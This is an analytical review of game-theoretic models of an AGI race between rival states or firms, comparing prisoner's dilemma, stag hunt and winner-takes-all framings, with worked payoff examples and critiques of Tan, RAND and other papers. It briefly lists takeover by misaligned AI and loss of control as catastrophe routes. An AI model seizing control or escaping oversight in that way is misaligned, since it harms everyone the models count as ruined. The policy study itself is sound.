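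Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the opposite assumption in a model of when two rivals deploy AGI. The probability that the AI is safe is 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the time spent on safety research before deployment and *λ* is how fast that research progresses. If *λ* is 0.5 a year, two years of research give a 63% chance of a safe AI and four years give 86%. Tan assumes this relation rather than estimating it from data, so it cannot refute the belief that the risk is fixed. But if the catastrophe is bad enough, that belief has to be exactly right for the race to be strictly competitive. If mutual restraint lowered the risk only from 0.30 to 0.29, both sides would prefer it to mutual racing, and the game would become a stag hunt once *c* passed about 20. Someone who thinks a loss of control would mean extinction may well put *c* above 20.

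This assumption is easily mistaken for a weaker one, that a side cannot lower the risk by waiting alone. Tan writes that a player who waits has no impact on the likelihood of a global catastrophe. That is plausible if the rival will deploy anyway, but the two could still lower the risk by waiting together, and in Tan's own formula a joint delay makes the AI safer. Suppose in the example that a single racer is enough to bring the full risk of 0.3, while mutual restraint brings none. A side facing a racing rival then cannot reduce the danger and does best to race. Yet for every *c* above 0.2 the game is a stag hunt, and each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

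### No risk at all

If a loss of control cannot happen, the example becomes the winner-takes-all race, in which the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1. If only one side races, its chance of winning is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.2. If both race or neither does, each has a chance of 0.5. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

The most reasonable argument for this view treats AI as an ordinary technology. Tan notes that in most research and development, a developer that skimps on testing risks only bounded losses, such as a delay, a lost investment or a damaged reputation. Leading AI companies also promote the idea of solving the alignment problem first and then building only aligned systems. If every developer could do this and did, nobody would release an AI capable of escaping control.

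To treat the race as strictly competitive, a person has to rule out many shared risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that wear society down until it collapses, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users intend. These hypotheses rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Not all of them would harm winner and loser equally, but a preventive war could easily ruin both. Even a government that is certain its AI will obey it therefore shares an interest with its rival in avoiding some of these catastrophes.

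The assumption that a catastrophe is very unlikely is much easier to defend than the assumption that it is impossible, and it also makes racing the dominant strategy unless the harm from a catastrophe would be enormous. But the two sides would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and both would want any safety measure that reduced the risk without affecting who won. In a strictly competitive race, no such measure could benefit both sides.

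### Defeat as bad as catastrophe

Some advocates of racing accept that a loss of control is possible but argue that losing the race would be no better. On that assumption, the catastrophe cost is 0 and racing is dominant in the running example. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides would still prefer an even chance at the prize to a catastrophe that ruins everyone.

Lowering the value of defeat reduces *c*, which is the harm of a catastrophe relative to defeat, divided by the gap between victory and defeat. If a government values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and a catastrophic loss of control at −100, *c* is 1. If it values defeat at −50 instead, catastrophe is only 50 worse than defeat, the gap between victory and defeat grows to 150, and *c* falls to a third. At −100, defeat is as bad as catastrophe. The race becomes strictly competitive only if the value of defeat falls to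 −300. Catastrophe is then halfway between victory and defeat, *c* is −0.5, and each side would rather see everyone ruined than let its rival win.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use AGI to dominate the world permanently, abolishing free elections and imposing totalitarian control. Because there would be no later chance to recover, a person could reasonably think this outcome as bad as losing control to a machine.

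Going further than *c* = 0 is harder to justify. In Tan's equations, a follower with no share of the prize gets 0 if the leader's AI is safe and suffers the full cost of ruin if it is not, so defeat is better than ruin, even though Tan writes of "the certain doom of the follower". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also raise the possibility that a victorious liberal democracy might leave others largely alone. Stopping at *c* = 0 supports an enforceable treaty as much as it supports racing, since each side would gain 0.15 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint.

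### Safe in our hands, ruinous in theirs

So far, both sides have agreed about how dangerous the race is. If each side is instead sure that its own AI would be safe however fast it was built, and that its rival's would end in a loss of control, it expects a payoff of 1 from winning and −*c* from losing. Their expected payoffs then add up to 1 − *c* whoever wins.

If a lone racer wins 80% of the time, it expects 0.8 − 0.2*c*, and its restrained rival expects 0.2 − 0.8*c*. At equal speeds, each expects 0.5 − 0.5*c*. Racing therefore raises a side's expected payoff by 0.3 + 0.3*c*, which is 0.3 at *c* = 0 and 0.6 at *c* = 1. A worse catastrophe gives each side more reason to race, because each thinks winning is the way to prevent it.

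Tan derives a milder version in which the beliefs are less than certain. He calls the extra incentive to deploy a "saviour premium" and puts it at *D* × (*π*_self − *π*_rival), where *π*_self and *π*_rival are the probabilities a side assigns to its own AI and its rival's being safe. *D* is the cost of ruin, measured in the same units as the value of AGI, whereas *c* is measured in units of the gap between winning and losing. If *D* is 20 and a side gives its own AI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 60%, the premium is 6. With a deployment cost of 10 and no payoff for second place, that side will deploy once AGI is worth 4.4. If it thought both AIs were 90% likely to be safe, it would wait until AGI was worth 11.1. If the premium exceeded 10, it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan sees the same reasoning in the public statements of several heads of AI companies.

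The race is strictly competitive in what each side expects when each believes its own AI is safe and the other's would be ruinous. The belief can be reasonable, because developers differ in competence and care, and if one is much safer, its victory lowers the risk for everyone, including the loser. But the two sides cannot both be right, and evidence about either AI could change the conflict by changing what they expect.

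A less obvious weakness is that the result depends on each side thinking that its own haste does no harm. Suppose each side accepts that racing would cut its AI's chance of being safe from 100% to 80%, but still expects ruin if the rival wins. At *c* = 1, mutual restraint is then worth 0 to each and mutual racing −0.2, while a lone racer expects 0.28 and its rival −0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, and both sides would gain from a joint slowdown even though each still sees the other as a threat. Conversely, if the two sides' beliefs mirror each other and neither thinks that speed affects safety, the expected payoffs add up to a constant for any probabilities of safety, and distrust only raises the stakes.

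The rivals could also trade safety techniques without slowing down. A side that expects its rival's AI to be ruinous should want that rival to have better techniques. If, after the exchange, each side gave the other's AI a 50% chance of being safe instead of none, each would value an even contest at *c* = 1 at 0.25 instead of 0. So even with these beliefs, the race is strictly competitive only if the sides choose nothing but their speed.

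### Harm to one side only

An argument for racing might assume a disaster that ruins only one side, though this is not a loss of control in the sense used so far. Suppose a catastrophe does B the usual harm of *c* = 1, while A loses only the prize. A then has *c* = 0, so racing is its dominant strategy. B still wants to match whatever A does, so both race. A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.05, whereas mutual restraint would have given each of them 0.5. Even A would prefer mutual restraint, because it offers an even chance of the prize without the risk that both sides lose it.

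For the payoffs to total 1 in every case, A would have to gain whatever B loses, so B's catastrophe would have to be worth 1 + *c* to A. At *c* = 1, that payoff is 2, which is as far above victory as victory is above defeat. A would have to value B's suffering for its own sake, in addition to the benefit of being left without a rival.

Unequal harm is most plausible in disasters that would not end civilisation. Tan's examples are large-scale economic disruption, the failure of critical infrastructure and the destabilisation of a democracy. Such an accident could do the most damage to the country that deployed the AI and let its rival move ahead. Tan assigns both players the same loss from ruin but acknowledges that their exposure would probably differ in practice. For a global catastrophe, though, his reason for including that loss in the follower's payoff is hard to dispute, since a state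 that did not build the AI is not immune to it.

If the harm did stay with whoever caused it, racing would be less attractive. In the running example, a restrained side would get 0.16 against a racing rival however bad the catastrophe was, because the rival's accident could not hurt it. If both raced, each would cause half of the accidents and get 0.35 − 0.15*c*. Restraint would be dominant once *c* exceeded about 1.3, compared with 1.9 when everyone shares the harm.

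## Models in which each side chooses once

In several published models, odds and risks like those in the running example follow from assumptions about how skilled each side is, how many precautions it takes and how much the outcome depends on luck. Each side makes one decision without seeing its rival's, and the race then runs to its end.

### How far teams cut their safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, published in a journal in 2016, each team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. The model allows any number of teams, *n*, and gives each a random skill between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. A larger *μ* makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting. At *μ* = 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up the largest possible skill gap. At *μ* = 5, it can make up only a fifth of that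 gap.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's skill, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All teams then face the same decision and choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra victory is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams, because winning gives it *s* on average and a rival's win gives it *s* × (1 − *e*). But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

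*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team then expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both took full precautions.

Five teams in the same position would choose a safety level of 0.2, which makes disaster 80% likely. Each team is less likely to win, so it loses less by taking risks, but at any given level of safety it gains as much from winning as it would with fewer teams. More teams can also make the race safer, but only under special conditions. When each team knows its own skill but nobody else's, weaker teams take greater risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

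The number of competitors also matters in a more recent working paper. According to UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, the paper finds that giving developers more resources can improve safety, especially when there are few developers, because they can then invest in both safety and capability. In the 2013 model, a team can increase one only by reducing the other.

### Where disaster ranks

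Since enmity never exceeds 1 in this model, no team prefers disaster (worth 0) to a rival's success (worth 1 − *e*). The scale may seem to leave out catastrophes far worse than defeat, because no payoff falls below 0, but it includes them. The gap between winning and losing is *e*, and disaster lies 1 − *e* below losing, so the catastrophe cost is

*c* = (1 − *e*) / *e*.

An enmity of 1 means *c* = 0, an enmity of 0.5 means *c* = 1, and an enmity of 0.1 means *c* = 9. Low enmity can therefore describe friendly rivals, or bitter rivals who think that disaster would be far worse than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues have the first case in mind when they recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. In the second case, evidence about the danger would be as effective as friendship. If there are two teams, *μ* = 1 and neither team knows anyone's skill, both choose full safety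 once they put *c* at 1 or more, however much they dislike each other.

The ranking excludes a strictly competitive race, which would require an enmity of 2 between two teams. In the two-team case above, both teams would gain from full precautions, yet they still run a 50% risk of disaster.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas.

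| Importance of skill and enmity | Nobody knows any skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own skill *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. If both skills are public, the leader bases its safety level on the gap in skill instead. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than that gap, so the leader lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the runner-up. The leader's safety level is then the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

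For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 and skills of 0.9 and 0.2, the leader's risk of disaster is 55% when skills are private and 30% when they are public. If the skills are 0.9 and 0.85, the risk is still 55% when they are private but 95% when they are public. Public knowledge therefore lowers the risk when the teams' skills are far apart and raises it sharply when they are close. Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result by saying that danger increases with knowledge, but they note the exception in the table's second row, where public knowledge is safer than private because enmity is low.

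Close races are so dangerous in this model because the higher score always wins, which lets a near-equal turn defeat into certain victory with a small cut in safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A side's chance of winning becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 10 and more than 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the 2013 results return.

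With luck in the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that a race in which nobody knows anyone's skill is never more dangerous than one in which each side knows only its own, but they reach a different conclusion about making skills public. In their main illustration, with *μ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private until *m* reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When skills are public, most of the danger comes from closely matched teams, which quickly become careful once a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory. When skills are private, the danger comes from weak teams that do not know how they compare with their rival, and their behaviour changes slowly as luck increases.

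The 2013 warning about information therefore applies best to the last stage of a race, when each side knows what it must do to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rose in this way during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take and was spending heavily to build one.

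Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer one historical case for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private knowledge. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but kept its true strength secret. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and by 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases show how the mechanism could work but do not test it, because they do not include a measure of the danger.

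In one extension, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, then at maximum enmity, with no knowledge of skills and no luck, each side's safety level halves. This is because half the benefit of a side's precautions now comes when its rival wins, and at maximum enmity the side gains nothing from its precautions in those cases. At *μ* = 1, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%.

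### A single shared cost

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) leave out skill and describe the race with four numbers. Two countries each choose baseline development or an accelerated version that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability *x*, less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost when AGI arrives, which represents dangers such as misuse, war between great powers and loss of control. Abraham and colleagues call this cost *c*, but this section uses *K* to distinguish it from the catastrophe cost.

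Against a rival on the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), and the country pays *K* for it. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *K*.

If *K* is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. They give no numerical example, but if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the border is at *K* = 2.

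| Choices | Payoffs at *K* = 1 | Payoffs at *K* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When *K* = 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival chooses, since 7 is more than 6 and 5 is more than 3. When *K* = 3, a country does best by making the same choice as its rival.

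No value of *K* makes restraint dominant in this model. Once a rival accelerates, a country loses *K* whatever it does, so it gains 2 by accelerating too. The model rules out chicken for the same reason. Both results depend on the assumption that the second country to accelerate adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if it did. In the running example, the second racer does add risk, and restraint becomes dominant if a catastrophe would be bad enough.

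Subtracting the shared cost from the winner's benefits also assumes that the winner keeps the prize after a loss of control. In a real loss of control, it would lose the prize too. In the example above, a country that accelerates alone expects benefits of 8, so a 20% chance of losing control would reduce that by 1.6, before counting any other harm. Leaving those losses out of *K* makes some stag hunts look like prisoner's dilemmas.

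The 2026 forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back, whereas in RAND's model somebody still develops AGI if both countries stay on the baseline. The post also assumes that a side that builds alone is sure to be first. Under these assumptions, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk of doom passes a threshold that depends only on how bad doom is compared with how good victory is, each measured from a world without superintelligence. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

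The value of defeat does not affect this boundary, because a side that expects its rival to hold back cannot be defeated whether it builds or not. But in RAND's model, a greater fear of defeat widens the gap between *A* and *B* and can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that stops development may therefore be easier to sustain than one that slows it, at least between rivals who fear each other's victory more than they want their own. The post's figures are less reassuring about leaders who expect a great deal from victory. One reader objected that a person in power might expect superintelligence to let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

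Rivals can also choose something other than speed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment.

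### A moratorium between equal rivals

Roussel and colleagues combine the graded contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues with a choice between two policies. In their May 2026 preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, they ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. A state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a level of 0.85. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

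A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. The winner's advantage, *W*, is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if both sides benefit equally. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*) × *C*] + P(lose) × [*t* × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*) × *C*],

where *s* is its own safety level and *t* is its rival's. The first part covers the cases it wins, in which its own precautions decide whether the result is safe. The second covers the cases its rival wins.

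The chance of winning depends on capability, on which sides race, and on an uncertainty parameter, *σ*. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one side always builds it, so *σ* measures how much luck affects who wins. It equals 1/*m* in the notation of Emery-Xu and colleagues. At *σ* = 0.1, a state that races alone against an equal rival wins 82% of the time.

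For equal rivals, let *B* now stand for the boost from racing, (1 − *s*)/*σ*, with *s* as the safety level of a racer. Mutual pausing is stable if

*C* ≥ ½ × *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) − 1,

and mutual racing is stable as long as

*C* < ½ × *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) − 1.

With *s* = 0.85 and *σ* = 0.1, the boost is 1.5. In a winner-takes-all race, mutual pausing is then stable when the cost *C* is at least about 1.59, and mutual racing is stable when *C* is at most about 8.86. Between these values both are stable, so the game is a stag hunt. At *C* = 5, for example, each state gets 0.50 if both pause and −0.325 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0.08 and its paused rival gets −0.43.

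The band is so wide because a second racer raises the risk of catastrophe only from 12% to 15%. The risk is 12% with one racer because it wins 82% of the time and 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. A state that pauses while its rival races therefore gives up much of its chance of winning and makes the world only slightly safer.

The trust a pause requires varies widely within the band. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to do the same. At *C* = 5, a 20% chance is enough.

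If the winner's advantage *W* is only 0.7, the two thresholds for *C* fall to about 0.81 and 5.91. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a smaller advantage makes a moratorium easier to sustain. This is correct if *C* stays fixed, but only because a smaller advantage then raises the catastrophe cost *c*. *C* is measured relative to the value of a safe victory, and *c* relative to the gap between winning and losing. The two are equal when *W* = 1. When *W* = 0.7, *c* is (0.3 + *C*)/0.7, so the thresholds for *c* are still 1.59 and 8.86.

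### Why a laggard may race when the leader pauses

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible games into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race at *σ* = 0.1, first between equals and then with one state ahead by 0.2 in capability.

| World | Stable outcome | Range of *C*, equal rivals | Range of *C*, leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
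| Preemption | Both race | below 1.59 | below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | none |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | none | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.86 | above 3.56 |

A leader that is 0.2 ahead wins 88% of the time if both sides pause, so it has little to gain from racing. Racing while the laggard pauses would raise its chance of winning to 97%, but each win would then carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. The laggard wins only 12% of the time if both pause. Racing while the leader pauses adds 0.15 to its score, which closes most of the gap and raises its chance of winning to 38%. It risks causing a catastrophe only when it wins, and it would have lost most of those contests if it had paused.

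At *C* = 2.5, the laggard gets 0.18 by racing alone and 0.12 by pausing. The leader still gets more by pausing (0.48) than by joining the race (0.37). The leader's pause also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to less than 6%, even if the laggard races.

A lead of this size also removes the trust problem. When *C* is above 1.35, the leader pauses whatever it expects the laggard to do, and when *C* is above 3.56, the laggard has no reason to race against a leader that has paused. Equal rivals at the same values of *C* could still both race because they don't trust each other.

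A longer lead does not make the laggard give up. With a lead of 0.5, racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 0.7% to 2.9%, and it still prefers to race at any cost below about 4.1. The danger to the world is then under half a percent. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

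### When safety can vary by degrees

The 2013 model already allowed catastrophe to be far worse than defeat, through low enmity, although Roussel and colleagues present this as an advance of their own model. In a winner-takes-all race, their *C* corresponds to an enmity of 1/(1 + *C*). Their more important change is to allow only two levels of safety, and the trust problem depends on it.

Suppose that equal rivals can choose any level of safety, as in the game of Emery-Xu and colleagues with public knowledge. A tiny cut *ε* raises a side's chance of winning by *m* × *ε*/4. Each extra victory is worth *s* × *e*, as before, and the cut adds *ε* to the risk in the half of cases the side would have won anyway. The balance is at

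*s* = 2 / (*m* × *e*).

At *σ* = 0.1, *m* is 10, and rivals would choose a safety level of 0.2 × (1 + *C*), up to a maximum of 1. If they put *C* at 2, they would choose a safety level of 0.6 and run a 40% risk. They would choose full safety only if they put *C* at 4 or above.

This weakens the moratorium at the lower end of the stag hunt band. At *C* = 2, a state whose rival has paused gets 0.50 by pausing, 0.45 by racing at a safety level of 0.85, and 0.53 by quietly cutting its safety to 0.95. Neither state would gain by racing openly, but the pause can still unravel as each answers the other's small cuts with its own. At *C* = 5 the same flexibility helps, because two states racing at 0.85 would each gain by adding a few precautions and could gradually return to full safety without trusting each other.

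Allowing only two choices is reasonable for some decisions. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments choose between broad policies rather than fine degrees of safety, and a ban on building superintelligence is a clearer line than a required level of care. They suggest adding a third option, developing with more attention to safety, and expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances. But the range in which both outcomes are stable depends on how much a racing state cuts its safety. If it cut only to 0.95, the range would be about 2.9 to 5.2, compared with 1.6 to 8.9 if it cut to 0.85.

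### What a single choice leaves out

None of these models is constant-sum. They differ on whether the shared interest in avoiding catastrophe is enough to produce restraint, mainly because of their different assumptions about how much danger the second racer adds and how finely a side can adjust its safety. Nobody has measured either quantity for an AI race, so the thresholds show how the incentives work, but a government cannot use them to determine which game it is in.

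The main versions also assume that both sides agree on the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues give the two countries the same view of the benefits and dangers, and Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact, leaving differences of belief to later work. They also treat each state as a single actor, although they note that a party facing an election every four years may make choices that harm the country in the long run. In most of the models, the race ends with the first AI, although a loser that carried on could still cause a catastrophe after the winner had built a safe system.

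Because each side chooses only once, neither can pause briefly, see whether its rival follows, and then decide whether to continue. The trust that a stag hunt requires must therefore exist before the game begins. Each side can also use knowledge of its rival only to compete, which helps explain why ignorance is so safe in these models. Over time, a side can also use that knowledge to check whether its rival is keeping to an agreement, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

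## Models in which the race unfolds over time

Two papers from 2026 model the race over time and reach opposite conclusions. In a May draft, Tan argues that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect when rivals deploy AGI. In September, Fudenberg and Koh found that a high enough risk of disaster can lead two profit-seeking firms to hold back without any government forcing them to.

### Why ruin drops out of Tan's race

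Two states are developing AGI, and the game ends when one of them, the leader, deploys it. The leader pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and yields a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise the AI is unsafe, and ruin costs each side *D*. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*) × *πV* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower: *S* × *πV* − (1 − *π*) × *D*.

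The expected cost of ruin appears in both lines, so it vanishes when we subtract one from the other. Leading is better than following whenever the prize exceeds

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*) × *π*),

which does not contain *D*. Tan calls this the preemption threshold, and he calls the disappearance of *D* the "cancellation effect".

He compares it with a survival threshold, the prize at which deployment has a positive expected value:

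(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / ((1 − *S*) × *π*).

This threshold rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where deploying has a negative expected payoff but coming second is worse.

Suppose the follower gets no share, the AI has a 60% chance of being safe, the prize is 100, the investment is 10 and ruin costs 200. The catastrophe cost *c* is then 2, because ruin is 200 below a safe defeat and the prize is 100. The leader expects 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and the follower expects −80. The preemption threshold is about 16.7 and the survival threshold is 150, so a prize of 100 falls between them, in the suicide region. If ruin cost 400 instead, the leader would expect −110 and the follower −160, so leading would still be better by 50. The survival threshold would rise to about 283, while the preemption threshold would stay at about 16.7.

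Tan concludes that making the potential catastrophe worse does not deter any state and only widens the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss. He also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

### If neither side deploys

Comparing the leader with the follower leaves out the case in which neither side deploys. Tan's survival threshold already gives that case a value of 0, because it is the point at which deploying becomes better than nothing. If its rival is waiting, a side gets 0 by waiting and −30 by deploying, so it does best to wait.

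Suppose that if both sides try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. Each side's expected payoff is then −55, the average of −30 and −80.

| A side's payoff | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | −80 |
| It deploys | −30 | −55 |

This game is a stag hunt, so neither side is forced to race. A side should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 45% likely to wait. If ruin meant a loss of 400, the payoff from deploying alone would be −110, and a 19% chance that the rival would wait would be enough to justify waiting. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the decision, and a warning shot could too. *D* cancels out of the decision only for a side that is sure its rival will deploy.

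The same calculation for other prizes, with ruin at 200, gives four different games:

| Prize | Best reply if the rival waits | Best reply if the rival deploys | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16.7 | wait | wait | waiting is dominant |
| 16.7 to 150 | wait | deploy | stag hunt |
| 150 to 283 | deploy | deploy | prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 283 | deploy | deploy | Deadlock |

The suicide region and the stag hunt cover the same range of prizes. When the loss from ruin grows, this range widens to include prizes at which deployment used to be dominant. A prize of 200 produces a prisoner's dilemma if the loss from ruin is 200 and a stag hunt if it is 400. The widening adds cases in which mutual waiting is an equilibrium, although Tan treats it as bad news. The boundary at 283 is Tan's benchmark for a planner who counts both sides' losses. Above it, the two payoffs from deployment add up to more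 than 0, so both sides prefer an even contest to waiting.

The draft also contains an algebraic mistake. Proposition 2 says that the suicide region exists if *D* is greater than (*πV*(1 − 2*S*) − *I*)/(1 − *π*), which is 125 in the example. But neither threshold depends on *V*, so the condition for one to be below the other cannot depend on it either. For a follower's share below one half, the correct condition is

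*D* > *S* × *I* / ((1 − 2*S*) × (1 − *π*)).

If the follower gets no share, any positive cost of ruin is enough. A prize of 100 falls inside the region when the cost of ruin is above 125. The two thresholds in Proposition 3 are subtracted in the wrong order, but the region does widen with *D*, as the proposition states.

Tan gives a reason for ignoring the case in which both wait. He says that the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues describes the period before a race, when restraint is still a choice, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. The payoffs do not establish this forecast of what the rival will do. His contrast with nuclear deterrence depends on the same forecast. His threshold for a nuclear first strike does rise with *D*, and with the numbers used here it is 150, the same as the survival threshold. The two cases differ because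 he assumes that a nuclear rival will not strike if it is not attacked and that an AGI rival will deploy.

There is a stronger argument for Tan's conclusion. Suppose both sides know that the prize will climb past 150 while safety stays at 60%. Each then expects the other to deploy at 150, where an even contest is worth −40. Deploying alone at 149 is worth −0.6, so each would rather move first. But then the rival has reason to deploy at 148, and the same reasoning applies at each lower prize down to 16.7. Tan doesn't make this argument, because he compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves timing to later research. *D* also matters again under this argument, because the reasoning starts from the survival threshold, which would be 1,350 if the loss from ruin were 2,000. The argument assumes that neither side can see the other preparing to deploy and react in time.

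### Liability and a share for the follower

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. One is a liability that falls only on the side that deploys, so that it does not cancel out. The leader would put up capital in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan notes that a liability triggered by the catastrophe itself would be useless because nobody would be left to pay.

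If the follower gets no share of the prize, a liability *P* raises the preemption threshold to (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *P*)/*π*. A liability of 200 raises it from 16.7 to 150, the survival threshold. Tan aims for the planner's threshold of 283, which requires a liability of 2*D*, or 400. For any particular prize, a smaller liability would be enough. At a prize of 100, being first is worth 50 more than being second. A liability of 125 cancels that advantage, because the leader expects to pay it 40% of the time, for an expected payment of 50.

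In Tan's formula, the liability applies only when the AI turns out to be unsafe, but his text describes a deposit that the leader loses after any uncertified deployment. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 160 would have the same effect as a liability of 400. Either way, Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. He expects the scheme to work best for severe but survivable failures, and he argues that even a partial liability would help.

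The other change is to give the follower a share of the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI. The share that raises the preemption threshold to the planner's level is

(1 − *π*) × *D* / (*I* + 2 × (1 − *π*) × *D*),

or about 0.47 in the example. With a prize of 100, the leader would then expect about −58 and the follower about −52, so nobody would want to be first. The required share approaches one half as ruin becomes more costly.

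Tan recommends combining the two, because a state might accept a large liability in exchange for total dominance. But he sets the follower's share at zero because he expects the winner to dominate in every domain, and a winner that strong could refuse to pay.

Verification has mixed effects in his account. A leader that knows its rival is years away from deployment need not worry about being preempted and can wait until deployment is worthwhile. Near the end of the race, though, a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

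### Racing and pacing

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past development, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

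Disaster can strike only while the frontier is above the threshold. The rate at which it strikes, called the hazard, may rise as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. They lose nothing else, so restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to society.

Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a rate *β*. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, an extra 0.1 of capability raises a firm's own profit by about 22% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If both firms advance by 0.1, both profits rise by about 11%.

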